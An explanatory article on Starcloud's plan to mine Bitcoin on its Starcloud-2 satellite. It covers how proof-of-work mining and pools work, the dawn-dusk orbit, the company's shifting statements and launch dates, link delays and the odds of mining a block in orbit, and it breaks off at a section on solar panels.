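# Starcloud's plan to mine Bitcoin in space

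## What Bitcoin mining is and what Starcloud builds

Starcloud, an American company that builds computing satellites, plans to mine Bitcoin in orbit. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, says it will be the first company to do so, using mining chips on its second satellite, Starcloud-2. TechSpot's *Starcloud wants to mine Bitcoin in space* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected launch date. Johnston also predicts that all Bitcoin mining will end up in space.

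### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central issuer. Computers keep copies of a public ledger, the block chain, and each new block adds a batch of recent payments. Because nobody is in charge, the network needs a rule for who may write the next block and a way to make old blocks hard to rewrite. Mining does both. Anyone may propose a block, but the other computers accept it only if it carries proof that the proposer did a great deal of computation to produce it.

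The proof uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a number of fixed length. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, whose output is a 256-bit number, from zero to roughly 10^77. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one character gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a desired output to an input that produces it, so a miner who wants a particular kind of output has to guess inputs.

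The miner's input is the block header, an 80-byte summary of the block. It holds a version number, a timestamp, the hash of the previous block's header, a code for the current target (the number the miner has to beat) and a Merkle root, a single hash that depends on every transaction in the block. The last field, the nonce, has no meaning; the miner changes it to get a new guess. *Bitcoin mining the hard way* (2014) explains how the Merkle root protects old payments. Altering a transaction changes the root and therefore the header's hash. Because the next header contains that hash, a forger would have to redo the work for the altered block and every later one.

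*Mining*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, describes the procedure for a miner who works alone:

1. The miner's software collects waiting transactions, adds one that pays the miner, and builds a header.
2. It sends the header and the target to the mining chip.
3. The chip puts the header through SHA-256, puts the result through SHA-256 again, and compares the final number with the target.
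4. If the number is too high, the chip changes the nonce and repeats step 3.
5. If the number is below the target, the software joins the header to the full block and broadcasts it. Other computers check it with one double hash and start on the next block.

Suppose a simplified hash function produced only whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, all equally likely, and the miner needed one below a target of 100. The miner tries nonce 0 and gets 483,920, then nonce 1 and gets 7,315, then nonce 2 and gets 902,644. All three are too high, so the miner keeps guessing. Each guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so finding a winning nonce takes 10,000 guesses on average, though it might take three or 40,000. That chance stays the same however many guesses have failed, so a miner can stop at any moment and start again later without losing progress.

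Bitcoin works the same way with larger numbers. If the target is T, a guess succeeds with probability of about T/2^256, and a block takes about 2^256/T guesses on average. Popular accounts often describe the goal as finding a hash that starts with a certain number of zeros, which Cook (2025), in *bitcoin proof of work*, calls a "zeroth-level approximation". A hash below a small target does start with zeros, but the target can lie almost anywhere between the cutoff for one number of zeros and the cutoff for the next.

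The block's first transaction pays the winning miner newly created coins, called the block subsidy, plus the fees that other users attached to their transactions in the block. The subsidy began at 50 bitcoins in 2009 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It has been 3.125 bitcoins since April 2024. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, compared this arrangement to gold mining, with processor time and electricity as the resources used. *6. Incentive 激励* reprints the passage with a Chinese commentary.

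### Why more machines do not make more bitcoins

Bitcoin is designed to produce one block every ten minutes, however many miners take part. Every 2,016 blocks, each computer on the network compares the time those blocks took with the intended 20,160 minutes, or two weeks (Fulmanski, *difficulty and target*), and scales the target in proportion. Miners usually quote the result as the difficulty, which rises as the target falls.

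Suppose all miners in the toy network together make 1,000 guesses a minute. With a target of 100, they find a block every ten minutes. Then new machines double the total to 2,000 guesses a minute. Blocks now arrive every five minutes and the next 2,016 of them take one week, so the rules cut the target to 50. Finding a block then takes 20,000 guesses on average, so blocks again arrive every ten minutes.

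New machines bring forward a few blocks before the reset and after that add nothing to the total. About 144 blocks a day pay out some 450 new bitcoins plus fees, and miners divide that sum according to their hash rate, the number of guesses each makes per second. A miner's expected daily income is

(own hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × 144 × (subsidy + average fees per block).

Any miner who adds hash rate, on the ground or in orbit, reduces everyone else's income. The formula gives only an average, which can be a poor guide to what a small miner earns in a given year. In the toy network, a miner who makes one guess a minute has a thousandth of the total hash rate and would wait about a week for a block. On the real network, one machine's share is so much smaller that its owner might never mine a block.

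Most miners therefore join a mining pool, which combines their hash rate and splits the rewards. To measure each member's work, the pool sets an easier target than the network's and asks members to send in every header that beats it. Each of these headers is called a share. If the toy pool sets its target at 10,000, one guess in 100 earns a share, and the 7,315 from nonce 1 would have counted. The pool then receives an average of 100 shares for every block it finds and can pay a hundredth of the block's proceeds for each. *Mining* uses the same ratio in its example. Occasionally a share also beats the network's target and wins the block. The member who found it cannot keep the reward, because the header already commits to a transaction that pays the pool. Once anyone on the network finds a block, work on the old header loses its value, and a share that arrives too late (a stale share) earns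 nothing.

### Chips and electricity

In Bitcoin's first years people mined on ordinary computer processors. Within a decade, miners moved to graphics chips (GPUs), then to chips with reconfigurable wiring, and finally to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), according to *A Case for Superconducting Accelerators* (Tannu, Das and colleagues, 2019). An ASIC does one task, and a Bitcoin ASIC can only compute Bitcoin's hash function.

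A general processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data in and out of memory. Mining needs almost none of that, and the chip's gain comes from leaving it out. SHA-256 processes a header-sized chunk of data in 64 rounds of simple arithmetic. The Goldstrike 1, an early ASIC that Tannu and colleagues take as their baseline, has a separate circuit for each round of both hashes, arranged in a row of 128 stages. At each clock tick, a new nonce can enter the row behind 127 earlier ones, and a finished guess can come out.

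Current machines contain hundreds of such chips. Farahani's *Bitcoin to the Moon* lists one model, the Antminer S21 XP, at 270 terahashes per second (TH/s), or 270 trillion guesses per second. At that speed, the machine would try all 4.3 billion values of the nonce in about 16 millionths of a second. The miner's equipment then changes a spare field in the transaction that pays the miner, which changes the Merkle root and gives the machine a new header to work on. The equipment can do this without requesting more data.

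Miners can all buy much the same chips, so they compete on energy per terahash, the joules a machine uses to make a trillion guesses (J/TH). The manufacturer Canaan says in *is compute going to space* that its current water-cooled machines use about 17.9 J/TH. A kilowatt is 1,000 joules a second, so at that efficiency each kilowatt produces about 56 TH/s. When a rival releases a better chip, the older machines still produce 56 TH/s per kilowatt, but the difficulty rises and the same guesses earn less. According to TechSpot, Johnston acknowledges that ASICs can go out of date faster than GPUs.

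A mining machine consumes no raw material and needs little labor, so electricity is its main running cost. Johnston estimates that an ASIC drawing one kilowatt costs roughly $1,000. It uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $438 at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the average Farahani gives for miners on Earth. In a little over two years, the owner has spent as much on power as on the machine. Miners have therefore gone wherever power is cheapest, and the proposal to mine in orbit extends that search.

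### Starcloud

Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded the company in 2024 as Lumen Orbit, the name under which Factories in Space's *Starcloud (Lumen Orbit)* (2024) first cataloged it. According to Starcloud's launch statement, Johnston had worked on satellite projects as a consultant, Feilden had designed folding solar arrays, and Oltean had been a software engineer on SpaceX's Starlink network. The company's main business is selling AI computing from data-center chips on solar-powered satellites. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite, carried an Nvidia H100 GPU into orbit in November 2025. By August 2026 the company had raised $450 million and was valued at $2.3 billion, according to CNA's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at $2.3 billion in latest funding*. CNA lists Nvidia as a new investor in the August round, although Observer had already named it as a backer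 in March. The phrase "Nvidia-backed" can overstate Nvidia's commitment, which The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (2026) puts at $25 million, a tenth of the round, citing one unnamed person.

Starcloud-2 is larger but still generates little power. *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026), a Russian report on the same funding round, gives its mass as 450 kilograms and its power as about 8 kilowatts, roughly what three electric kettles draw. The mining chips will share that power with a cluster of GPUs.

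### The dawn-dusk orbit

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit circles Earth in about 90 minutes and can spend more than a third of that time in the planet's shadow, where it must run on batteries or switch its chips off. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, identifies Starcloud-2's orbit as a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which largely avoids this problem.

Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the bulge's gravity slowly rotates the plane of a tilted orbit. For a low satellite that passes close to the poles, engineers can choose the height and tilt so that the plane turns by just under one degree a day. Earth moves around the Sun at the same rate, 360 degrees in about 365 days, so this orbit, called sun-synchronous, keeps nearly the same angle to the sunlight all year. In the dawn-dusk version, the orbit follows the line between day and night, and the satellite's panels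 can face the Sun almost without a break. Google has also picked a sun-synchronous orbit for its planned AI satellites, as it confirmed in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*.

At the heights most satellites use, Earth's tilt brings part of each lap of such an orbit into shadow for some weeks around one of the solstices, although the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd writes in *keeping it cool mining bitcoin in space* that the panels are always in sunlight. Farahani puts use of the panels at 90 to 95 percent over time, compared with about 25 percent for a solar farm in West Texas, 30 to 33 percent in northern Chile and a world average of 15 to 17 percent.

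Johnston makes a bigger claim, that a square meter of panel yields eight times as much energy in space as on Earth. The two claims are compatible because sunlight is also stronger above the atmosphere, at about 1,380 watts per square meter, against the 1,000 or so at which manufacturers rate panels for the ground. With both stronger light and longer hours, a panel in space yields about eight times as much energy as one at an average site on Earth, about five times as much as one in West Texas and about four times as much as one in northern Chile. Johnston's figure is fair for an average site, but a miner looking for cheap solar power would build somewhere sunnier.

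### Why anyone would mine there

Engineers have known for decades that solar panels work well in space, but getting the power to Earth would take microwave or laser beams and large receiving stations, with heavy losses along the way. Farahani, who works for the mining-services company Luxor, argues that mining removes the need to send the power down. The satellite uses the electricity where it is generated and radios back a short string of numbers that a pool will pay for. Little data has to go up either, since a pool can describe a job in about a kilobyte and the chips can then make guesses without further input. Most other computing that people might buy from a satellite involves moving far more data in and out.

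A miner also loses nothing by stopping, so Farahani suggests that a satellite could switch its power to the GPUs whenever a better-paid AI job arrives and return to mining when the job ends. The pool pays miners without a customer contract, so mining could earn money from power that would otherwise go unused.

The idea of mining Bitcoin in space is older than Starcloud. Todd gave a conference talk on solar-powered miners in space in 2017, and later concluded that there is no fundamental physical obstacle, but that launch costs would have to fall before it could be economically viable.

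The argument for mining in orbit also applies to remote sites on Earth. Because mining needs only power and a low-bandwidth data link, miners can set up at an oil field and burn gas that the operator would otherwise flare off. Johnston told an interviewer that miners already generate electricity this way for two to three cents per kilowatt-hour. An orbital miner would have to compete with them for the same 450 bitcoins a day.

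## What Starcloud has said and what it has booked

Most of what outsiders know about the mining plan comes from remarks Johnston made over a few days in March 2026. Since then Starcloud has raised money, moved its launch date and booked rockets, but has said very little more about mining.

### The March interview

Johnston was a guest on HyperChange, a YouTube channel where an investor known as Gali covers technology companies, on March 5, 2026, the date given by the Thai news site MGR Online. Three days later, Basu (2026) quoted Johnston in *Startup Plans First Bitcoin Mining Test In Space With Orbital ASICs* as saying, "We'll have some Bitcoin mining ASICs on the second spacecraft launching later this year."

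A Ukrainian report, PaySpace Magazine's *Коли Біткоїн почнуть майнити у космосі*, includes more of the conversation. Johnston listed ways Starcloud might earn money, such as launching its own chips and selling GPU time to Amazon's cloud business, and added that there would be a bit of Bitcoin mining too. He also called mining potentially one of the most compelling uses of computing in space, because chips are Starcloud's biggest expense and ASICs cost far less per kilowatt than GPUs.

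According to MGR Online, Johnston wants Starcloud to become the "Equinix of space", a reference to a company that rents out room in data centers. Starcloud would supply power, cooling and communications, and customers would install their own chips, so mining chips in orbit could belong to a customer instead of Starcloud.

Johnston repeated the plan on X that weekend. He wrote that he expected mining in space to become "a massive industry in itself", according to Live Bitcoin News' *Starcloud to Pioneer Bitcoin Mining in Space*, and predicted in the same post that all mining will move there. He was more careful with the magazine PCMag, describing mining as a future business and saying, "We think we'll be the first to mine a coin in space."

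Live Bitcoin News distinguishes between the interview, the X post and the PCMag comments. Other outlets combined them, so the same remark can be attributed to different sources. For example, Basu attributes Johnston's estimates of break-even launch costs to the interview with Gali, while Live Bitcoin News attributes them to PCMag.

In HyperChange's *Bitcoin Mining In Space Is Coming* (2026), a follow-up episode on March 9, Gali disclosed that he had invested in both SpaceX and Starcloud. No published account of the interview includes a number of chips or a hash rate.

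### The March funding round

On March 30, Starcloud announced that it had raised $170 million. Its press release said Starcloud-2 would have a very large radiator, generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1, and be the company's first satellite to run commercial work, with the cloud company Crusoe as an early customer. The release did not mention mining, and neither did Via Satellite's *Starcloud Raises $170M to Fund Orbital Data Center Plans* (2026), a trade report that followed the release closely.

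Two other reports on the same funding round mentioned mining hardware. Payload's *Starcloud Raises $170M Series A at $1.1B Valuation*, whose reporter had spoken to Johnston, listed "some bitcoin-mining circuits known as ASICs" among the equipment, and The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation* listed "a bitcoin mining computer". So more than three weeks after the earlier interview, Starcloud was apparently still telling journalists that the satellite would carry mining hardware.

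### The September reports

Two technology sites brought the plan back into the news on September 22. Tom's Hardware's *‘We’ll be the first to mine Bitcoin in space’ says Nvidia-backed startup* attributed Johnston's remarks to a "recent interview with Documenting Bitcoin". TechSpot wrote that Johnston had shared the interview "earlier this year".

TechSpot was right about the timing, and Johnston's remarks were not new. Tom's Hardware printed his sentence about ASICs on the second spacecraft exactly as Basu had on March 8. The remark about compelling uses and the price comparison between a GPU and an ASIC both match PaySpace Magazine's account.

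A LinkedIn post embedded in TechSpot's article points to the same week. LinkedIn encodes each post's creation time in its identification number, which gives the milliseconds since the start of 1970 when divided by 2^22. This post dates from March 7, 2026, two days after the HyperChange interview. Documenting Bitcoin had probably reposted a clip from that interview, which Tom's Hardware then mistook for a new one.

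Two days later, HardverFokusz.hu's *Bitcoin-bányász műholdat indít a Starcloud* (2026), a Hungarian report, presented the story as a Starcloud announcement of a 2026 launch. It probably derives from the Tom's Hardware article, since the two share several details, including a total of four planned satellites.

Tom's Hardware found no mention of Bitcoin or ASICs on Starcloud's web page for the mission. On that page, Starcloud offers other satellite operators a place to process their data in orbit, and offers customers on the ground secure storage and computing. The page dates from before the March interview, so it could just be out of date. But a May press release doesn't mention Bitcoin or ASICs either, and lists the four core components of Starcloud's satellites as solar panels, radiators, GPUs and laser terminals.

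These omissions are weak evidence against the plan, because a company that sells AI computing might well leave a side experiment out of its sales material. But they mean that the evidence for the plan comes from Johnston's statements and posts and from reporters' lists of the payload.

### How the launch date moved

Starcloud was planning a second launch well before it talked about mining. In an early post on the website of Y Combinator, the startup program that backed it, Starcloud said it had booked its first launch for May 2025 and its second for the second half of 2026. The table covers the second launch from that point on.

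| When | Who | Date given for Starcloud-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | Starcloud, on Y Combinator's site | Launch in the second half of 2026 |
| By July 2025 | Starcloud, on its mission page | "Fully operational" by 2026 |
| March 5, 2026 | Johnston, quoted by Basu | "Later this year" |
| Late March 2026 | The Next Web | October 2026 |
| May 26, 2026 | Starcloud, in a press release | "In eight months" |
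| August 2026 | The Next Web | Two satellites on flights in 2027 |
| September 22, 2026 | Tom's Hardware | "Later this year" |
| September 22, 2026 | TechSpot | Early 2027 |

Eight months from May 26 is late January 2027, so the launch slipped by about three months between March and May. The new date appeared in passing in a release about a contract for laser links, which may be why some reporters missed it. Tom's Hardware repeated "later this year" from the March interview, which was out of date by September. TechSpot quoted the same interview but gave a launch date that matches the May release and the August bookings.

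Particle News gave 2027 as the target for the Starcloud-2 mission even earlier, in a summary of Starcloud's application to operate 88,000 satellites and of new Nvidia hardware for space. That date may have referred to the start of service, since Sacra reported in May that Starcloud was aiming for full operations in 2027 and that Crusoe hoped to sell some GPU capacity from orbit early that year.

None of the September reports gives a launch date later than early 2027, but a further delay would not be surprising. Starcloud-1 launched on November 2, 2025, about six months after the date the company first booked. The same delay from October 2026 would put Starcloud-2 in orbit in April 2027.

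The type of booking also limits Starcloud's control over the launch date. According to The Next Web, the company has places for two satellites on 2027 rideshares, launches whose space and cost many customers share. Starcloud-1 also flew on a rideshare, aboard a SpaceX Falcon 9. A rideshare costs far less than a whole rocket, but the launch company sets one date for everybody, and a customer whose satellite isn't ready must find room on a later flight.

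Those two places are enough to test whether Starcloud can mine on one satellite. An industry in orbit would need far more, and as of August the company had not said whether it had any other launch contracts. It has ordered some parts for a larger fleet. The May contract with SpaceX covers more than 50 laser terminals, two for each of at least 25 satellites. The terminals connect to SpaceX's Starlink network, so a satellite can exchange data with Earth without waiting to pass over a ground station. Starcloud expected the first terminals to be in orbit within a year of signing.

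### What Starcloud-2 will carry

In his March interview, Johnston had already described a pair of satellites. Starcloud-2 was to launch in late 2026, followed in 2027 by Starcloud 2.1, a near-copy with about the same power and some reliability fixes. The two satellites The Next Web listed in August are probably this pair, with both launches now in 2027. The mining chips were to go on the "second spacecraft", which means Starcloud-2. Starcloud has not said whether 2.1 will carry any.

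The main payload is a group of GPUs, including at least one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the type that flew on Starcloud-1. There will also be an Amazon Web Services server, which the news outlet Payload identifies as Outposts hardware. Amazon normally installs Outposts in customers' own buildings so they can run its cloud software there.

The satellite will unfold a radiator, a panel that sheds heat as infrared light. Starcloud's release said it would be the largest *commercial* deployable radiator sent to space. Payload reported that the company claimed it would be the largest deployable radiator ever in orbit, which can't be right because the International Space Station has much bigger ones.

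The power figures are harder to reconcile. The Next Web gives 8 kilowatts for each satellite, and Starcloud promises 100 times the power of Starcloud-1. If both are true, Starcloud-1 generated only about 80 watts. Its H100 can draw 350 to 700 watts at full load, depending on the version, so the satellite would have had to charge a battery and run the chip in bursts, which is possible on a test flight. If Starcloud-1 instead had enough solar power to run its GPU continuously, perhaps 800 watts including everything else on board, Starcloud-2 will have about ten times as much. The company may also be comparing one satellite's average power with the other's peak. For mining, the 8 kilowatts matter more than the multiple because they limit what the chips can do.

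It is not known how much of that power the miners will get. Johnston estimates that a single Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPU draws about a kilowatt, and the satellite will carry several GPUs as well as the Amazon server. Crusoe plans to sell computing time on a Starcloud satellite, and The Next Web reports that the two companies will also run AI models for US government agencies. These customers would presumably take priority over mining.

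Starcloud has not disclosed

- how many ASICs it will fly, or which model;
- their combined hash rate;
- which mining pool they will join, if any;
- how much income it expects from them;
- whether it will own them or carry them for a customer.

The rough size of the equipment is unclear. Johnston mentioned "some" ASICs, The Next Web described one computer, and PaySpace Magazine described several miners. This is partly because people use "ASIC" for both a single chip and a complete machine with hundreds of them. Johnston's example, an ASIC that draws a kilowatt, has to be a machine or a large group of chips. "Some ASICs" could therefore mean a small circuit board that uses a few tens of watts or a miner that uses much of the satellite's power.

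The 8-kilowatt power supply limits how much Bitcoin the satellite can mine. At the 17.9 J/TH of Canaan's water-cooled machines, the whole supply would produce about 450 TH/s, roughly the output of one or two ordinary mining machines on the ground. The real figure will be lower because the GPUs need power too. The choice of mining pool also matters, because a pool records every share it accepts, and that record would be the easiest way for outsiders to check that the satellite's account had earned anything.

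### Rivals for "first"

Basu wrote in March that nobody had yet succeeded in mining Bitcoin in space. Several companies had used blockchain technology in space without trying to mine. SpaceChain sent blockchain hardware to the International Space Station in December 2019. Satellites have carried Bitcoin nodes, computers that keep a copy of the ledger and check new blocks but do not compete to produce them. Blockstream broadcasts the Bitcoin blockchain to the ground by satellite.

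Reports usually name Intercosmic Energy as Starcloud's rival. Its founder, Nick Moran, spent ten years as a refinery operator and became interested in Bitcoin in 2017. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Mining in Space*, an early profile, listed the people he wanted to recruit: an aerospace engineer, a programmer who knew mining chips well and a specialist in managing heat. When the podcaster bramk interviewed him for *Bitcoin Mining in Space?!*, Moran was raising money, filing patents and seeking a co-founder with satellite experience. He was aiming for a first full deployment between 2028 and 2032, possibly after a trial on an existing structure such as the space station.

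Intercosmic's design differs from Starcloud's. Farahani describes a CubeSat, a small satellite built from ten-centimeter cubes, in a highly elliptical orbit. A satellite in such an orbit moves slowly when it is far from Earth, so it spends most of its time well away from the planet's shadow. Intercosmic is targeting about 23 hours of sunlight a day. Farahani also says the satellite would be exposed to less radiation than in low orbit. That is doubtful, because orbits of this shape usually cross the Van Allen belts, where Earth's magnetic field traps fast particles.

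Based on these dates, Starcloud is at least a year ahead. Moran does not seem to mind. He told bramk, "I just want this to happen," when asked about someone doing it before him.

A surprise entrant could threaten Starcloud's claim more than Intercosmic does. A single mining chip needs only a few watts and a slow data link. Many small satellites could provide both, and their owners would not have to announce their plans in advance. Gali wondered on HyperChange whether SpaceX might also mine Bitcoin. Companies could also disagree about what counts as being first. Johnston spoke of being first to "mine a coin", but pools pay out in small fractions of a bitcoin, so a satellite could receive its first payment long before it had earned a whole bitcoin.

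### How much weight the statements can bear

Johnston should know what his company plans to fly, and he named a particular satellite. Starcloud has also carried out a comparable plan, to put an H100 in orbit, though late. It is reasonable to believe that in March 2026 the company intended to put mining chips on Starcloud-2 and could do so.

It is less certain whether the chips are still on the satellite. Engineers often drop or shrink secondary equipment in the months before a launch, when limits on weight, heat and power become firm, and an experiment that no customer has paid for is easy to cut. The reports from March 30 are the last that appear to draw on new information from the company about the mining hardware. TechSpot and Tom's Hardware both wrote in September as if the plan were still in place, but they quoted remarks that were six months old.

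On the other hand, a few chips are light and cheap, so they are easy to keep. At Johnston's price of about $1,000 for a kilowatt of ASICs, the company could justify flying some for the test data or the publicity of being first, even if they never earned back their launch cost. Including a few ASICs on Starcloud-2 therefore doesn't show whether the company expects mining in orbit to be profitable.

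## Whether a satellite can take part in Bitcoin mining

A mining chip makes the same guesses in orbit as on the ground, apart from occasional bit errors caused by radiation, but its link to the pool is different. The satellite has to receive notice of each new block soon after a miner finds it, and its shares have to reach the pool before the next block is found.

### One job, from pool to satellite and back

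Most pools and miners communicate through Stratum, a set of message formats. In its original version, the pool sends each job as a line of text. Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* lists the fields in this line. The main ones are the previous block's hash, the two halves of the transaction that pays the pool, and the hashes the miner needs to work out the Merkle root. The miner fills the spare field between the two halves with its own counter, which it changes when it runs out of nonces.

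A block can hold 4,000 transactions, but the pool doesn't have to send them because the miner needs only enough hashes to compute the Merkle root. The root comes from combining the transactions' hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one is left. Twelve rounds are enough for 4,096 transactions, and the miner needs one hash for each round. Each hash takes up 64 characters as text, so the 12 hashes take up 768 bytes and the whole job takes up between 1 and 1.5 kilobytes. Pools commonly send a job about every 30 seconds to include newer transactions, and another whenever anyone finds a block. That adds up to about 400 bits per second, or 4.5 megabytes a day.

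The satellite sends back even less data. To report a share, it sends the job ID, its counter value, the time and the winning nonce, which total 100 to 150 bytes. The pool rebuilds the header, hashes it twice, and accepts or rejects the share.

The pool also controls how often shares arrive by making the share target harder for a fast miner and easier for a slow one, aiming for perhaps one share every ten seconds. *A clockless vardiff strands a slowing miner* (2026), a post on a forum for Bitcoin developers, describes a weakness in software that adjusts the target only when a share arrives. The pool can measure a miner only through its shares, so if they stop, this software can't make the target easier.

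If Starcloud-2's operators cut mining power by 99 percent to run the GPUs, shares that used to arrive every ten seconds would come about every 17 minutes, and the pool might treat the satellite as if it had stopped working. The satellite's average pay per guess would stay the same, because pools pay more for harder shares.

A newer version, Stratum V2, uses compact binary messages and splits the job in two. Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail* explains that the pool can send most of a job before anyone has found the previous block. When someone finds that block, the pool sends the block's 32-byte hash and the miner starts immediately. In the original version, the pool has to send the whole job again. Even with V2, a satellite that is out of contact cannot start on the next block, because the hash it needs does not exist until someone finds the current block.

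### What a short delay costs

Suppose a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the pool and the satellite, and the pool receives a new block at noon. The satellite works on an obsolete header until the update arrives 50 milliseconds later. The shares it found in the last 50 milliseconds before noon are also lost, because they reach the pool after the block has changed. Each new block therefore wastes 100 milliseconds of the satellite's work, the time of one round trip. Blocks arrive every 600 seconds on average, so the loss is one part in 6,000, or about 0.017 percent.

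Measured losses are somewhat higher. Farahani reports that miners whose round trip to Luxor's pool takes 100 milliseconds or more may have about 0.1 percent of their shares rejected because of the delay, which is equivalent to losing 600 milliseconds per block. Some of the difference probably comes from the time miners take to switch jobs. Spark's *Stratum V2* cites a test by the mining company Hashlabs in which the switch took about 325 milliseconds with the original protocol and 1.42 milliseconds with V2. Adding 325 milliseconds to the round trip brings the calculated loss to 0.07 percent, fairly close to Luxor's figure.

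A miner that loses 0.1 percent of its shares loses 0.1 percent of its income, or about nine hours' worth of mining a year. Farahani puts the delay between low orbit and the ground at 10 to 50 milliseconds and expects orbital miners to do well on Luxor's pool, although Luxor has not tested this.

### What happens out of contact

These figures are for a link that is always open. A satellite that communicates directly with ground stations has a link only while it is above a station's horizon.

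Starcloud has not published Starcloud-2's altitude, but it told US regulators that its later constellation would fly between 600 and 850 kilometers up. At 600 kilometers, a satellite circles Earth in about 97 minutes and stays above a given station's horizon for at most 13 minutes. Ten minutes of usable contact on every orbit would require a station near one of the poles, where the paths of a satellite in near-polar orbit converge. Even then, the satellite would be out of contact for 87 minutes at a time, during which the rest of the network would find about nine blocks.

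A satellite that loses contact with its mining pool can keep working on its last job, which stays current for ten minutes on average. The shares it finds during the gap count only if contact resumes before anyone finds the next block. For a gap of t minutes, the chance of that is e^(−t/10).

| Time out of contact | Chance that the work done meanwhile still counts |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 98% |
| 1 minute | 90% |
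| 10 minutes | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 87 minutes | 0.02% |

A satellite with one polar station would be paid for about ten minutes in every 97 and would lose roughly 90 percent of its possible income. With a station at middle latitudes and four ten-minute passes a day, it would lose more than 97 percent. If it found a winning block header between passes, it would almost certainly lose that block too, because other miners would have extended the chain before it could report.

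More ground stations would shorten the gaps between passes but would add to the cost. The operators could also switch off the mining chips during those gaps and give the power to the GPUs.

### The Starlink relay

The laser terminals Starcloud ordered in May would largely solve this problem by sending the satellite's data through the Starlink network. Muon Space (2025), a satellite maker that has ordered the same terminals, expects near-continuous contact with its spacecraft instead of brief contact as they pass over ground stations.

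The extra distance through the relay adds little delay. Light covers the terminals' rated range of 4,000 kilometers in about 13 milliseconds, and even a route halfway around the world would take about 67 milliseconds each way, plus processing time. By the earlier calculation, the satellite would lose 0.02 percent of its shares to that round trip. Brief interruptions while a laser switches from one Starlink satellite to another would also do little harm, as long as the pool keeps the miner's session open. The terminals benefit miners by keeping them in constant contact. Their capacity of 25 gigabits per second is tens of millions of times what mining needs.

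The first Starcloud-2 should carry Starlink lasers. Johnston said in May that the lasers would go on all of the company's planned satellites "starting with Starcloud-2", according to SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. Starcloud did not say in its press release which satellite would get them first. No public statement since then has confirmed that they are on board.

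The terminals are also new to satellites outside SpaceX's own fleet. SpaceNews reported that Muon's first satellite with a Starlink link was due in early 2027, and that the space-station company Vast had postponed its own to no earlier than the first quarter of that year. If Starcloud-2's lasers failed, it could still submit shares while passing over ground stations, but it would earn perhaps a tenth as much.

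### The odds of finding a block

Nobody measures the network's hash rate directly, but anyone can estimate it from the difficulty. At a difficulty of 1, a block takes about 2^32 guesses, or 4.3 billion, and the number rises in proportion. The network makes that many guesses in about 600 seconds, so

network hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 ÷ 600.

A difficulty of 145 trillion gives about 1.04 × 10^21 guesses per second, or 1.04 zettahashes per second (ZH/s).

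If all of Starcloud-2's 8 kilowatts went to machines as efficient as the Antminer S21 XP, at 13.5 J/TH, they would produce about 590 TH/s, or one part in 1.75 million of the network's hash rate. The network finds a block every ten minutes, so the satellite would find one every 33 years on average. With Canaan's machines, at 17.9 J/TH, the average would be 44 years.

The GPUs will need some of that power, and Johnston said in SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* that the cloud and edge-computing contracts already signed would pay for Starcloud-2. The table therefore also includes two smaller allocations. All allocations are calculated at 13.5 J/TH and a difficulty of 145 trillion, with the link always open. The last column includes only the block subsidy at its present level.

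| Power for mining | Hash rate | Average wait for a block | Chance of a block in five years | Time to earn 0.001 bitcoin in a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kilowatts | 590 TH/s | 33 years | 14% | 4 days |
| 1 kilowatt | 74 TH/s | 270 years | 2% | 1 month |
| 50 watts | 3.7 TH/s | 5,300 years | 0.1% | 20 months |

The average wait to find a block is proportional to the difficulty. At a difficulty of 174 trillion, it would be 40 years at full power. A lucky satellite could find a block on its first day, but a company that wanted to show results within a year or two would join a pool.

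### What "first to mine Bitcoin in space" could mean

A satellite would meet the easiest version of the claim by submitting one share that a mining pool accepts. At one share every ten seconds, Starcloud-2 could do this within a minute of starting to mine, and even a 50-watt board should do it within an hour. The proof would be in the pool's records. *How to Benchmark Pool Stability Across a Full Difficulty Epoch*, a guide from the mining pool ViaBTC, separates what the pool reports, such as accepted and rejected shares, from the hash rate that the miner's own equipment reports. Outsiders should ask for the pool's figures, which Starcloud could provide by making its account page public.

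A payout takes longer, because many pools hold a miner's earnings until they reach a minimum. If the minimum were 0.001 bitcoin, a kilowatt of ASICs would reach it in a month, but a 50-watt board might take most of two years. The payment would be easy to check, because it would appear on the block chain, and Starcloud could publish the receiving address beforehand and ask the pool to confirm what the payment was for.

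Mining a whole block would be the most impressive result and the least likely. Anyone could see the block on the block chain, and if Starcloud mined alone, it could link the block to itself by having the first transaction pay an address it had already announced. If Starcloud mined in a pool, that transaction would pay the pool, which would have to confirm whose machine had found the block.

Being first to "mine a coin," as Johnston put it, would be hard if that means a whole bitcoin. Mining in a pool at full power, Starcloud-2 would earn about 0.09 bitcoins from the subsidy in its first year. Because the subsidy keeps halving, next in about 2028, the satellite's total at constant difficulty would level off at around half a bitcoin, however long it lasted. To mine a whole coin, it would realistically have to find a block by itself, which would pay 3.125 bitcoins at today's subsidy.

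None of these records would show that the work took place in orbit. A block header has no field for location, and a machine on the ground could send shares to the same account. To address this, Starcloud could invite someone from the pool to watch its operators switch the satellite's miners on and off. The satellite's power use and the rate of shares in the pool's log should then rise and fall together.

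## How much solar panel and radiator a miner in orbit needs

A satellite that mines Bitcoin has to collect sunlight to power its chips and get rid of the same amount of energy as heat. If Starcloud-2 used all of its 8 kilowatts for mining, it would need roughly 40 to 65 square meters of solar panel and 8 to 11 square meters of radiator.

### Solar panels for 1 and 8 kilowatts

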